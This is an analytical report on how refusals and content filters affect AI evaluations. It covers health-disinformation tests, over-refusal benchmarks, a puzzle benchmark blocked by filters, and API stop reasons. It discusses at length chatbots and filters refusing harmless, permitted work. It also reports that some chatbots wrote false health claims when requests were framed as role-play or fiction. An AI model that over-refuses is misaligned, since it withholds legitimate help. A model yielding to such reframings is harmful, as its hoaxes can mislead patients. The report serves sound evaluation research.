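Refusing NewsGuard's malicious prompts was often sensible, because declining to write a convincing hoax may prevent harm. Tests made up only of such requests have the opposite weakness to fact-checking benchmarks, because a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

### Health disinformation from six chatbots

In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over four days in November 2025. They made 90 requests for false health claims on six subjects, including vaccines and cancer. A third of the requests asked for the text outright, a third used role-play and a third presented the text as fiction. The researchers used the public versions with default settings and started a new conversation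 for each request. Two researchers separately judged whether each reply presented the false claim as fact, and they agreed on every one.

The table gives the share of replies that contained disinformation. The last column combines the other three.

| Chatbot and model | Direct | Role-play | Fiction | All 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
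| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% | 60% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% | 64% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% | 67% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% | 73% |

The mix of requests affects the ranking. On direct requests alone, Gemini ties for first place and Grok comes last, but over all 90 requests Grok does slightly better than Gemini. Gemini refused every direct request but wrote disinformation in response to 58 of the 60 indirect ones. Modi and colleagues conclude that its safeguards respond mainly to how a request is phrased. Someone who wants a hoax can try again by framing the request as a story, so such safeguards could be especially bad for fact-checkers, who have no reason to disguise a request and often quote the false claim word for word.

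ChatGPT and Copilot also differed greatly, although both used models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The cause could be the model version, or the instructions and filters that Microsoft adds to Copilot. A result for one product does not reliably predict the result for another product built on a similar model.

The zeros for ChatGPT and Claude don't show how many of the 90 requests they refused, because the researchers grouped refusals with corrections of the false claim and with replies that included a clear disclaimer that the content was inaccurate. A correction helps a worried reader more than a bare refusal. A false text with a disclaimer is less safe than either, because the user can delete the disclaimer before posting. The test also included no legitimate health questions, so it doesn't show whether the two best chatbots got their scores partly by being too cautious.

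Refusing was probably right in nearly all of these cases. A persuasive false claim about a cancer cure could lead someone to put off treatment. The researchers had a good reason to ask, but the chatbots presumably had no way to detect it.

### False posts in a simulated social network

Refusals were much rarer when the falsehoods were mostly harmless. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, built networks of six agents, each a language model that exchanges messages with its neighbours, keeps notes and searches a shared set of web pages. One agent, the fabricator, had instructions to promote a false claim, and the other five judged it for themselves. The 540 claims concerned invented things, such as a new member of a pop group or a wristband that no company ever sold. The fabricator started each run by writing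 a supporting article that the others could then find.

Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly refused to write that article for 13 of the 540 claims (2.4 percent), and Claude Opus 5 refused for 3. The other eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never refused. The instructions for the article told each model that it believed the claim, and the models usually wrote as if they did. When Yu and colleagues asked about the claims directly, with no discussion or search results, each model accepted fewer than 1 percent of them, so belief in the claims doesn't explain why the Claude models nearly always complied.

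Claude Sonnet 4.5, a predecessor of Sonnet 5, produced no disinformation in Modi and colleagues' test. The subject matter probably explains much of this contrast, because Yu and colleagues' eight domains include entertainment, mathematics and commerce but not health or politics. Yu and colleagues don't report which claims led to the 16 refusals, so it is unclear whether the Claude models refused the more harmful claims in particular.

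Yu and colleagues excluded refused claims from their main results, which give the share of the five other agents that accepted a claim by the end. For Sonnet 5, this share averaged 35.1 percent across three network layouts, the lowest of the ten models. Assuming the same 13 refusals in each layout, the average would have been 34.3 percent if the refused claims had been counted as convincing no agents, and 36.7 percent if they had been counted as convincing all five. Opus 5 had the next lowest average, 39.9 percent, so Sonnet 5 would remain lowest however its refusals were counted.

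Leaving out the refusals makes sense for measuring how far a falsehood spreads once someone has written it. A measure of how much damage a model would do if asked to spread falsehoods should count refusals as cases with no damage. The distinction hardly matters here because there are so few refusals, but it would matter a great deal for a model that refused half the requests.

Most of these refusals prevented no harm, because the experiment ran in a closed system and a post about an imaginary island misleads nobody for long. The commercial claims are closer to real abuse. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation which found that paid services had published many promotional articles online about a smart wristband that didn't exist. Several AI assistants later recommended the wristband.

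### One study, two scoring rules

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) treated refusals in two ways. They trained five models to reply more warmly and compared each with its original version on four sets of questions. They counted a refusal as correct on the set about disinformation and conspiracy theories, but removed refusals before scoring the medical, trivia and common-misconception sets.

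The disinformation set counts refusals as correct, as NewsGuard did in its audit of Russian stories. The rule has the same drawback here, because the set consists of questions, such as whether Hitler died in Berlin in 1945, and a refusal leaves them unanswered. The rule would better suit requests to write a hoax. The other sets test knowledge, and a refusal to suggest a diagnosis is little evidence of how much medical knowledge a model has.

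The table shows how many times each model refused before and after the warmth training. Each version gave 2,675 replies on the disinformation set and 14,000 on each of the other sets, because the researchers asked the questions in many variants.

| Model | Disinformation, original / warm | Medical, original / warm | Trivia, original / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 67 / 12 | 633 / 50 | 18 / 80 |
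| Llama-8B | 65 / 66 | 708 / 56 | 45 / 61 |
| GPT-4o | 3 / 5 | 40 / 35 | 3 / 4 |
| Mistral-Small | 9 / 60 | 60 / 91 | 14 / 147 |
| Qwen-32B | 1 / 23 | 32 / 64 | 7 / 93 |
| All five | 145 / 166 | 1,473 / 296 | 87 / 385 |

If refusals on disinformation had counted as errors, the original Llama-70B's error rate would have risen by 2.5 points and its warm version's by 0.4, so warmth training would have looked about 2 points less harmful. For Mistral-Small, the same change would have made the training look about 2 points more harmful. These effects nearly cancel across all five models, so the reported average increase in errors of 5.2 points would barely change.

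The medical results are more sensitive to how refusals are handled. The original Llama models refused more than twelve times as often as their warm versions, so excluding refusals removed about 5 percent of the originals' replies and almost none of the warm versions'. If the refusals were spread evenly over the variants, counting them as errors would shrink the reported average gap of 8.6 points between warm and original models by somewhat less than 2 points. If the originals mostly refused the hardest questions, removing those questions also made them look more accurate than they were.

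Removing refusals also hides a change in behaviour, because warmth training made both Llama models answer many medical questions they had previously declined. Readers judging whether warm chatbots are dangerous would want to know how often those extra answers were wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI", and they also counted replies that claimed a lack of knowledge as refusals. A reply that used one of these phrases and then endorsed a conspiracy theory would therefore have counted as correct.

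### Two error rates

A model can wrongly refuse a legitimate request or wrongly fulfil a harmful one. Each mistake has its own rate:

over-refusal rate = legitimate requests refused / all legitimate requests

harmful-compliance rate = harmful requests fulfilled / all harmful requests

The harmful compliance rate is a share of harmful requests, and the over-refusal rate is a share of legitimate ones, so a test made up of one kind of request can measure only one of the rates. Modi and colleagues' test measures harmful compliance, and a set of fact-checking tasks measures over-refusal. Researchers can measure both with a mixed set only if they label the two kinds of request and report the results separately.

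An early benchmark of this kind, XSTest (2024), pairs 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones. OR-Bench (2025) is much larger and includes 1,319 difficult prompts that seem toxic but are benign. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested four models on both, and on SORRY-Bench, which has 450 clearly harmful prompts and thousands of rewordings of them. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused.

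| Model | SORRY-Bench, original wording | SORRY-Bench, reworded | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 23% | 41% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66% | 14% | 38% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56% | 19% | 36% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 75% | 76% | 100% |

A single refusal rate, like those in the XSTest column, may not show whether a model refused the right prompts. If Mittal used the whole set, a perfect model would refuse only the 200 unsafe prompts out of 450, or 44 percent. GPT-4.1's 41 percent could therefore mean that it made almost no mistakes, or that it refused about 185 safe prompts and fulfilled every unsafe one. But o4-mini refused about 340 prompts, of which at most 200 were unsafe, so it must have refused more than half of the 250 safe ones.

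Even that doesn't establish that the model itself was overcautious. Mittal ran all four models through Microsoft's Azure service and counted the provider's blocks as refusals, along with any reply shorter than 30 characters. A rate of 100 percent on OR-Bench is so extreme that a filter or a technical fault may well have caused it. Mittal also says the OR-Bench set has 1,319 prompts in one place and 1,974 in another. If the larger set includes some harmful prompts, that column mixes the two kinds of error too.

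DeepSeek refused a larger share of the OR-Bench prompts than of the clearly harmful ones. Taken at face value, this means it was both too strict with harmless requests and too lax with harmful ones. Making it more or less cautious overall would reduce one error but increase the other, so it would need to get better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

The design of *RefusalBench* could help measure this, although it tests abstention. *RefusalBench* takes questions that models could answer from a supplied text and introduces slight, moderate or severe flaws. A model should still answer when the flaw is slight, and decline otherwise. On the simpler of its two test sets, GPT-4o failed to decline in only 4.3 percent of the cases where it should have, which would look excellent if reported alone, but it wrongly declined more than 60 percent of the answerable questions.

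The same approach would work for misinformation. A researcher could take one hoax and ask a model to write it as a convincing post, to fact-check it, and to explain why people share it. The subject and much of the vocabulary would stay the same, so a model that refused all three requests would probably be reacting to the topic.

### Why half the refusals can be mistakes

Even a fairly accurate filter can refuse more legitimate requests than harmful ones, because legitimate requests are usually far more common. Suppose a company receives 2,000 requests about misinformation, 100 of them harmful. If its filter refuses 90 percent of the harmful requests and 5 percent of the legitimate ones, it refuses 90 harmful requests and 95 legitimate ones.

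| | Harmful | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90 | 95 | 185 |
| Fulfilled | 10 | 1,805 | 1,815 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Just over half of the refusals are mistakes, although the filter handles 95 percent of legitimate requests correctly. This proportion depends heavily on how many of the requests are harmful. If 20 of the 2,000 requests were harmful, the same filter would refuse 18 harmful requests and 99 legitimate ones, so 85 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. If half of the requests were harmful, about 5 percent of its refusals would be mistakes.

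The company may still be right to keep the filter on. It stops 90 harmful requests and 95 legitimate ones, which is worthwhile if fulfilling a harmful request does even slightly more damage than refusing a legitimate one. Making the filter stricter is harder to justify. If a stricter version caught 95 percent of the harmful requests but stopped 10 percent of the legitimate ones, it would prevent 5 more harmful replies and refuse 95 more legitimate requests, or 19 for each additional harmful reply prevented. That could still be acceptable for dangerous medical claims, but probably not for rumours about a pop group.

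### What company rules cover

For EU DisinfoLab's *Terms of (dis)service* (2025), Sessa compared the published policies of 11 chatbots, looking for explicit references to misinformation and to related abuses such as scams and impersonation. Sessa found that some policies never mention misinformation, and those that do rarely define it. Without a definition, it is unclear whether a rule against "misinformation" covers a person who quotes a false claim to correct it.

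OpenAI's rules are mostly about what the user is trying to do. As of November 2025, its *Usage policies* forbid using its services to manipulate or deceive people, and list fraud, impersonation, political campaigning and election interference among the prohibited uses. The ban on deception shouldn't affect requests to check a hoax, because checking one isn't deceptive.

The more detailed OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids fake endorsements, fake voter letters and deceptive synthetic media. It lets campaigns and advocates summarise research and public records for internal use. It doesn't mention fact-checking, but two of its provisions could cause difficulty for fact-checkers. One bars all users from campaign messaging at scale, including messages that only imply support or opposition. A group that automatically posted corrections of a candidate's false statements might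 be unsure whether this covers them. The other notes that OpenAI restricts profiling people or inferring sensitive attributes about them. Asking why a named person shared a political picture comes close to that, which is another reason not to assume that every refusal of claimant intent prediction is a mistake.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a new version of the Model Spec organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of these values settles whether a model should write false posts to help train volunteers to recognise them. Faithfulness to the user's intent favours writing them, while harm minimization may favour refusing, depending on the claim.

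*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the Model Spec with the old one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters for misinformation because requests from a propagandist and a fact-checker can contain the same hoax.

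Researchers who use other companies' models face similar uncertainty. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. It reports large differences in how strict and specific they are, and identifies grey areas for legitimate research in security, psychology and computational social science. Misinformation studies often fall under computational social science. Fact-checkers may be fairly safe under rules against deception, but explicit permission would protect them better, and a company that wanted fewer mistaken refusals could easily add it.

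### Whether models follow the rules they state

Mittal's audit suggests that a model's answer to a user who asks what it is willing to do would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Mittal asked each of the four models about its policy in 45 categories, ranging from sexual violence to copyright infringement, including what it did by default, what exceptions it made and whether the wording of a request mattered. Mittal then scored how often each model's behaviour matched its stated rule, from 0 to 1.

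The scores were 0.80 for o4-mini, 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.29 for DeepSeek and 0.25 for Llama. In one case, DeepSeek stated that it always refused requests for religious proselytizing, but then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The four models stated the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories.

Refusals also affect this ranking. In 13 categories, o4-mini gave no policy clear enough to test, in some cases because it declined to describe one, and Mittal left those categories out of its score. Counting them as zero lowers o4-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.57, barely above GPT-4.1's.

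Mittal used DeepSeek-V3.1 to sort the stated policies into types and calls it external to the models under test, but it is one of the four. GPT-4o agreed with DeepSeek's classifications 87 percent of the time, which is reassuring for most of the results, but the disagreements mainly concerned o4-mini.

A more serious limitation for fact-checking is that all 14,072 violations came from clearly harmful prompts. The audit found that models were often more permissive than their stated rules, but it didn't test whether a model whose stated rule is to check claims about politicians will do so when asked. The stated rules are also the models' own descriptions and may differ from company policy.

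### When caution is worth the cost

False posts can keep misleading people after their author stops. Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator halfway through some runs but left its articles online. Among agents running two small models with public weights, acceptance of the claims changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds. If people behave at all similarly, preventing a hoax does considerably more good than removing its author later.

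A strong model's refusal may be useful even if it only forces a propagandist to use a weaker model. Yu and colleagues found that when Opus 5 played all six agents, 47 percent of its honest agents accepted the false claims. When the small Qwen3-8B wrote the false material instead, only 10 percent did. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 were 52 and 31 percent. These results partly answer the common objection that refusing achieves little because anyone can download a model that will comply.

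This evidence is limited because the second test used a sample of 100 claims, the readers were models, and a model may accept more claims when they are written in its own style. The effect was also reversed for Llama-3.1-8B, whose agents accepted more claims when Qwen wrote the posts.

Companies have an incentive to refuse more often than would be best for the public. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as one of its goals. A hoax written by ChatGPT can become a news story, but its refusal to do a fact-check almost never will.

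The main argument for answering is that people need help dealing with false claims far more often than they need to be stopped from making them. Corrections also work, at least in Yu and colleagues' simulation. Without any countermeasure, 84 percent of the honest agents accepted the false claims. This fell to 57 percent when the shared web pages included one article refuting each claim, and to 28 percent when every agent was sent a correction. Both methods require someone to restate the false claim, so a model that avoided the subject couldn't help with either.

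OpenAI has argued against unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the spec, endorses letting people explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". It also describes that version as covering every reason for which the company intends its models to refuse, so by that standard a refusal for any other reason was a mistake.

Some legitimate work requires writing new false claims. Yu and colleagues used Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 to help produce the claims for their experiment, and researchers who build detectors of misleading captions need examples to train and test them. Refusing every such request would obstruct this work, but a model that always complied would also help anyone who pretended to be a researcher.

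Partial answers avoid some of the conflict. A model asked for a hoax can explain why people find the claim convincing and what is wrong with it, without supplying a finished post. Such replies would often give a fact-checker most of what they needed, and a propagandist much less. A benchmark would have to score partial answers separately, since counting them as either full answers or refusals would hide this benefit.

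A company could also confirm that an account belongs to a fact-checking organisation and relax its restrictions for that account. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a comparable arrangement for American election authorities, who get special access to models so that they can find weaknesses in their systems. In the example of 2,000 requests, if 500 of the legitimate ones came from verified fact-checkers and bypassed the filter, mistaken refusals would fall from 95 to 70. No additional harmful requests would get through unless someone misused a verified account.

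Freelance journalists and ordinary readers would still get the same refusals, and the company would decide who counts as a fact-checker, even when the claims were about its own products. Verified accounts would also complicate benchmarks, because a research team with one could report that a model answered almost every question even if it regularly refused the same questions from the public.

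## Content filters that blocked a puzzle benchmark

The effect of refusals on misinformation tasks is hard to measure because the requests are sensitive and people can dispute the right answers. A benchmark of logic puzzles avoids both problems, since its texts are harmless inventions and a computer has proved that each puzzle has exactly one solution. This makes it possible to measure the effect of blocking on its own, and that effect can be very large. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came last of 25 models, scoring 0.023 out of 1, because a content filter blocked 585 of the 600 puzzles.

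### How the puzzles work

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) describes a program that invents a small world of facts, such as which crate belongs to whom, and hides clues to them in old documents. The documents include letters, receipts and logbook margins from a port, a manor, a hotel, a theatre or an observatory. In one puzzle, a chandler's invoice "read 3", a photograph has a pencilled note on the back, and a witness remarks that the harbour manifest matched the consignment tag. The model must work out all the facts and then take the action that a rule in the documents requires, such as registering or holding a consignment. For every puzzle, a logic solver checks that only one solution fits the clues and that removing any clue would allow a second.

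The 600 items come from 120 such worlds, each presented five times. Some presentations state the question, some give the documents without a question, and one per world gives the facts and constraints in formal notation. The paper's main table ranks the models by their F1 score on the facts, reported here on a scale from 0 to 1, and the comparisons below mostly use that score. A stricter measure, task success, requires every fact and the final action to be correct. Eisner's headline measure is task success on the items that state no question.

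### How far the blocks moved the ranking

Filters blocked a large share of the items for four Claude models but none for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Four models from other companies missed items because of network failures, and the table includes the two that missed the most. The answered-only scores below are estimates, calculated by dividing each published score by the model's coverage. The rankings exclude Fable 5.1 because it answered too few items.

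| Model | Blocked | Network failures | Answered | All-items score | Answered-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 50 | 550 | 0.906 (6th) | 0.99 (1st) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 0.680 (18th) | 0.68 (22nd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 155 | 0 | 445 | 0.669 (19th) | 0.90 (9th) |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 157 | 443 | 0.628 (22nd) | 0.85 (13th) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 206 | 1 | 393 | 0.625 (23rd) | 0.95 (3rd) |
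| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 0 | 424 | 0.573 (24th) | 0.81 (18th) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 585 | 1 | 14 | 0.023 | 0.99 |

Claude Fable 5 rises from 23rd place to third. Haiku drops four places, although none of its answers has changed. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 have almost the same all-items score, Kimi K3 because of a poor connection and Claude Fable 5 because of a filter. A reader who saw only that score would think both were mediocre at solving puzzles.

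Fable 5.1's results can be used to check the method. Eisner reports that the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on each of the 14 items that were not blocked. If blocked items count as zero, the published score of 0.023 over 600 items gives an average of about 0.99 on those 14 (0.023 × 600 / 14). That average is within the reported range, so the published score must count each blocked item as zero.

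### Whether the answered items resemble the blocked ones

Dividing by coverage assumes that a model would have done as well on the blocked items as on the rest. That would be reasonable if the items were missing at random, as they would be if the filter had picked them by lot. Otherwise the estimate could be wrong in either direction. For Claude Fable 5, which lost 34.5 percent of the items, the score without any missing answers would have been

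0.625 + 0.345 × *b*

where *b* is its average on the items it lost. If *b* is 0.95, the total is also about 0.95. If the lost items were much harder and *b* is 0.5, the total is 0.80, which would put the model around 15th against the other models' published scores. If *b* is 1, the total is 0.97 and Fable 5 comes first. The data are compatible with almost any place in the table.

The filter clearly did not block Claude Opus 5's items at random. It stopped all 120 items in formal notation but only 56 of the other 480, or 12 percent. The model's answered-only score of 0.81 therefore measures only its work on prose. Other models' averages include the formal items, which are presumably easier because they state the constraints outright. If Opus 5 had answered all of those correctly, its overall score would have been about 0.85.

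Adjusting for coverage cannot fix this gap, because the data are missing for a whole condition. It is better to report a separate score for each way of presenting the puzzles, with "no data" for Opus 5 on formal notation, and to compare models only on conditions for which they all have data. The 120 blocks are also weaker evidence than 120 independent blocks would be, because all the formal items presumably use the same template, and a single phrase in it might have triggered every block.

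A similar gap can appear between difficulty levels. GPT-6 Astra's success rate when given no question fell from 98 percent on the easiest puzzles to 57 percent on the hardest, but Eisner notes that its network failures were also concentrated at the hardest level. If the 600 items are spread evenly over the six levels, each level has 100, so Astra's 50 network failures could account for most of the apparent decline.

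For the Claude models, the timing of the blocks also matters. Eisner writes that the filters acted before the puzzle reached the models, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a classifier can stop a request before any output or partway through a reply. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that on several of its biology benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after about 1,900 tokens (word fragments) of output. If that also happened with the puzzles, longer solutions would have given the filter more text to flag, and hard puzzles would have been more likely to be blocked. The 14 puzzles that remained are some evidence against this, since several were among the hardest in the collection.

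### Reporting blocks as missing

Eisner argues that a benchmark that scores blocked items as failures partly ranks models by how well they get past filters. Eisner proposes reporting these items as missing and treating the affected scores as lower bounds. The proposal is sound, and *EnigmaForge* publishes the counts needed to recalculate the scores.

However, the paper only partly follows its own advice. Its main table sorts the models by the all-items score, so a reader who skips the discussion of filters will see Fable 5.1 in last place. The table also gives Claude Fable 5 a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.67. That interval accounts for the choice of puzzles but counts each blocked item as a true zero, so it is far narrower than the range of 0.625 to 0.97 that the missing items allow. Eisner states that the leading models' scores range from 0.57 to 0.97. The lower figure is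 Opus 5's, but after dividing by coverage, the lowest score in the table is about 0.67.

The "earned decisions" column in the same table treats blocked items differently. It counts correct actions by a model that also recovered the whole world correctly, which is almost the definition of task success. Yet Fable 5.1 scores 1.7 percent on task success, the lowest of all, and 71.4 percent on earned decisions, the third highest. Its 14 answers are only 2.3 percent of the 600 items, so the earned decisions figure must leave out the blocked ones. Claude Fable 5 ranks 15th on task success and sixth on earned decisions. Some of that difference may come from details of the definitions, but most of it probably comes from a change of denominator that the column headings don't show.

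A simple improvement would be to print the lower and upper bounds side by side, calculated as for GPT-4o's missing verdicts, and to leave a model unranked when its range is too wide. The range for Fable 5.1 is 0.02 to 1.00 because there are only 14 answers out of 600.

### Why a filter might stop a harmless puzzle

Nobody has established the cause of the blocks. The API can name the policy area behind a block, but Eisner doesn't report these labels. Anthropic lists five areas: cybersecurity, biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other harms. It acknowledges that benign work can trigger blocks in every area except the one about reasoning.

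The puzzles' plots probably didn't trigger Fable 5.1's filter, because it blocked 97.5 percent of the items and their stories were very different. A more likely trigger is something all the prompts share, such as the instructions or the required answer format. Anthropic warns that asking for a "reasoning" or "trace" field in a structured reply commonly causes a block for reasoning extraction. EnigmaForge requires structured answers. If its format includes such a field, rewording one line might have let most of the puzzles through. This is a guess, but it is easy to test, and the 17,400 published records might already contain the answer if they kept the labels.

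The differences between Claude models are also hard to explain. Anthropic's list of models whose classifiers can decline a request omits Haiku 4.5, which had no blocks, but it also omits Sonnet 5, which had 155. Opus 5.5 is on the list, yet it answered 591 items. Anthropic adjusts its safeguards separately for each model and policy area, so a block on one Claude model does not reliably predict a block on another.

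The content of these puzzles almost certainly did not justify blocking them, since knowing who owns an imaginary crate cannot help anyone do harm. But if the format did ask for the model's private reasoning, the filter may have correctly applied Anthropic's rule to a request whose writer did not mean to ask for that.

The study has other limits. It has one author, who ran each model in a single configuration and didn't vary the prompts. It dates from September 2026, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. None of this affects the arithmetic of the ranking, but the block rates could be quite different in another test, or in the same test a month later.

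### Telling a block from other failures

An evaluator who saves only the text of each reply often cannot tell why an answer is missing. The API usually also returns a status code, which shows whether the request succeeded, and a stop reason, which shows why the reply ended, but companies use these fields differently.

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes a classifier block as a normal, successful response with the stop reason "refusal". Software that checks only for errors will miss it, and software that reads only the text may record a blank answer. Claude also sometimes returns an empty reply with "end_turn", the stop reason for a reply that finished normally, so a blank answer doesn't prove there was a block. If a block interrupts a reply, Anthropic advises discarding the partial text, which could otherwise be graded as a wrong answer.

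OpenAI, by contrast, uses "refusal" in its API reference for a type of content that the model itself produces. A reply that a filter cut short has the status "incomplete" and the reason "content_filter". A script that counted "refusal" labels from both companies would therefore add Anthropic's provider blocks to OpenAI's model refusals. In its guide to structured outputs, OpenAI promotes the label as a way for programs to detect refusals, and notes that a refusal may not match the format the developer requested.

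Google's guide to its safety settings and Microsoft's Azure documentation call the stop reason a "finish reason" and give blocked prompts a separate label:

| What happened | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stopped the prompt | Success, stop reason "refusal" | Error, for example "invalid_prompt" | Block reason | Error, "content_filter" |
| Filter stopped the reply | Success, stop reason "refusal" | Incomplete, "content_filter" | Finish reason, for example "SAFETY" | Finish reason "content_filter" |
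| Reply reached the length limit | "max_tokens" | Incomplete, "max_output_tokens" | "MAX_TOKENS" | "length" |

None of these labels covers a refusal that the model writes as ordinary text.

A network failure normally produces an error code for a server fault or an overload, or no response at all. Resending the request helps tell a network failure from a block, because a network failure often clears, while Anthropic warns that a blocked request will usually be blocked again on the same model. Error codes can mislead, though. In *O1 (mini & preview) API*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an "invalid_prompt" error for ordinary program code, with a message that the prompt might violate the usage policy. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) records an incident on 29 July that increased these errors for about an hour and a half. Anyone running a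 benchmark during that time could have logged a technical fault as a policy decision.

Blocks can also depend on an account's other activity. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold will start to receive errors and may lose access to the model. According to OpenAI's help pages, recent activity can also bring temporary checks on every request to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever its subject. A few suspicious-looking items early in a run might therefore reduce the number of later, harmless items that get answered, and two laboratories could get different results from the same questions.

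*EnigmaForge* counts a complete reply as answered even if it is invalid, meaning that the grading program can't interpret it. One of its controls, which copies out the story, therefore has full coverage although all 600 of its replies were invalid. Opus 5 had 35 invalid replies among its 424. These presumably scored zero, in which case its average on the valid replies was about 0.88, compared with 0.81 on all 424. Some of the 35 could be refusals in the model's own words, which would also fail the format check.

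### How leaderboards score blocked items

Large leaderboards had the same problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lets developers send a blocked request to a second model, called a fallback. The fallback's answer replaces the missing one, but the score then reflects a combination of models.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it had refused. Counting those refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56 percent and the model's rank from second to 94th. The difference between the two scores means that Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered 37.6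 percent of the questions. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.4 percent of the questions itself, and at least 89 percent of those answers were right.

In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave both results for that model too. The largest effect was on SRE Bench, where a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The published percentages correspond to 60 successes with that help and 28 without it:

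| Rule for SRE Bench | Score |
|---|---|
| Fallback answers count | 22.9% (60 of 262) |
| Fallback-assisted tasks count as failures | 10.7% (28 of 262) |
| Only tasks without fallback count | 42% (28 of 67) |

The last row is calculated from the other two. It probably overstates Fable 5.1's performance, because only 32 of the 195 assisted tasks (16 percent) succeeded. Either the fallback models were much less able, or the filter mostly stopped the harder tasks. The choice of rule changed the overall Vals Index by only one point, which is a good reason to publish the figures for each benchmark as well as the average.

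Agents' Last Exam, another test in the DeepLearning.AI article, compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without the fallback model. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of them, against 23.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8. This comparison is more informative because it removes the fallback model's contribution without counting blocks as errors, but it still leaves out any tasks the filter stopped.

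Artificial Analysis, which runs one of the best-known overall rankings, includes fallback answers in its scores. It recorded a fallback in about 8 percent of tasks for Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and it reports that other models produced about 4 percent of the output for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 led the ranking with 66 points to Opus 5's 63, but it might well have lost that lead if fallback answers had counted as failures.

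Under the general rules in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, reviews the remaining failures by hand and withholds results that persistent failures have distorted. If every available API for a commercial model blocks a question, this "may lower scores", though the company considers the effect immaterial. Individual tests have their own rules. A test that uses long documents scores errors and missing attempts as zero. A test of factual knowledge contributes two figures to the overall index, accuracy and the avoidance of false answers, so a refusal that the grader marks as "not attempted" lowers the first but can raise the second.

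Filters can also change after benchmark results are published. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* found that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on a software engineering test when Anthropic re-released it than it had in June. Mercor attributes the drop mainly to a new cybersecurity classifier, which flagged more harmless coding requests and sent them to Opus 4.8.

Content filters caused far fewer problems for the research group Epoch AI on another set of harmless puzzles. An outside auditor recommended that Epoch report filter failures separately from wrong answers, and an October 2026 update to its *Chess Puzzles* (2025) lists 25 filter failures in 14,800 attempts, or 0.17 percent. Epoch doesn't break that figure down by model. The benchmark has 100 puzzles, so if all 25 failures came from one model's single pass through them, that model would have lost a quarter of its answers.

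## Refusals removed before scoring

The puzzle benchmark's main table counts every blocked answer as a failure, but studies of bias often delete refusals before calculating scores. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, measured what this deletion removes. They tested three small models with public weights, so their results don't show how often commercial models refuse. The study is useful because the researchers kept the deleted replies and recalculated the scores with them included.

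### What the filter took out

The first set of prompts asked each model how it would feel about situations such as renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a current or past mental health condition. The second asked what someone should do in cases such as a request for housing assistance. Each set produced 360 replies, 180 about each nationality.

All the confirmed refusals came from one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

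| Prompts | Refused, North Korean | Refused, American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model would feel | 43 of 60 (72%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 2.15 |
| What someone should do | 58 of 60 (97%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 1.76 |

The second ratio is lower only because Llama refused nearly everything about North Koreans, which left little room for the ratio to rise. The gap in percentage points is slightly wider in the second set (42) than in the first (38), so a report should give the rates as well as the ratio.

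Deleting the refusals hides this gap. It also leaves very little to score, since only two of Llama's replies about North Koreans remain in the second set, compared with 27 about Americans.

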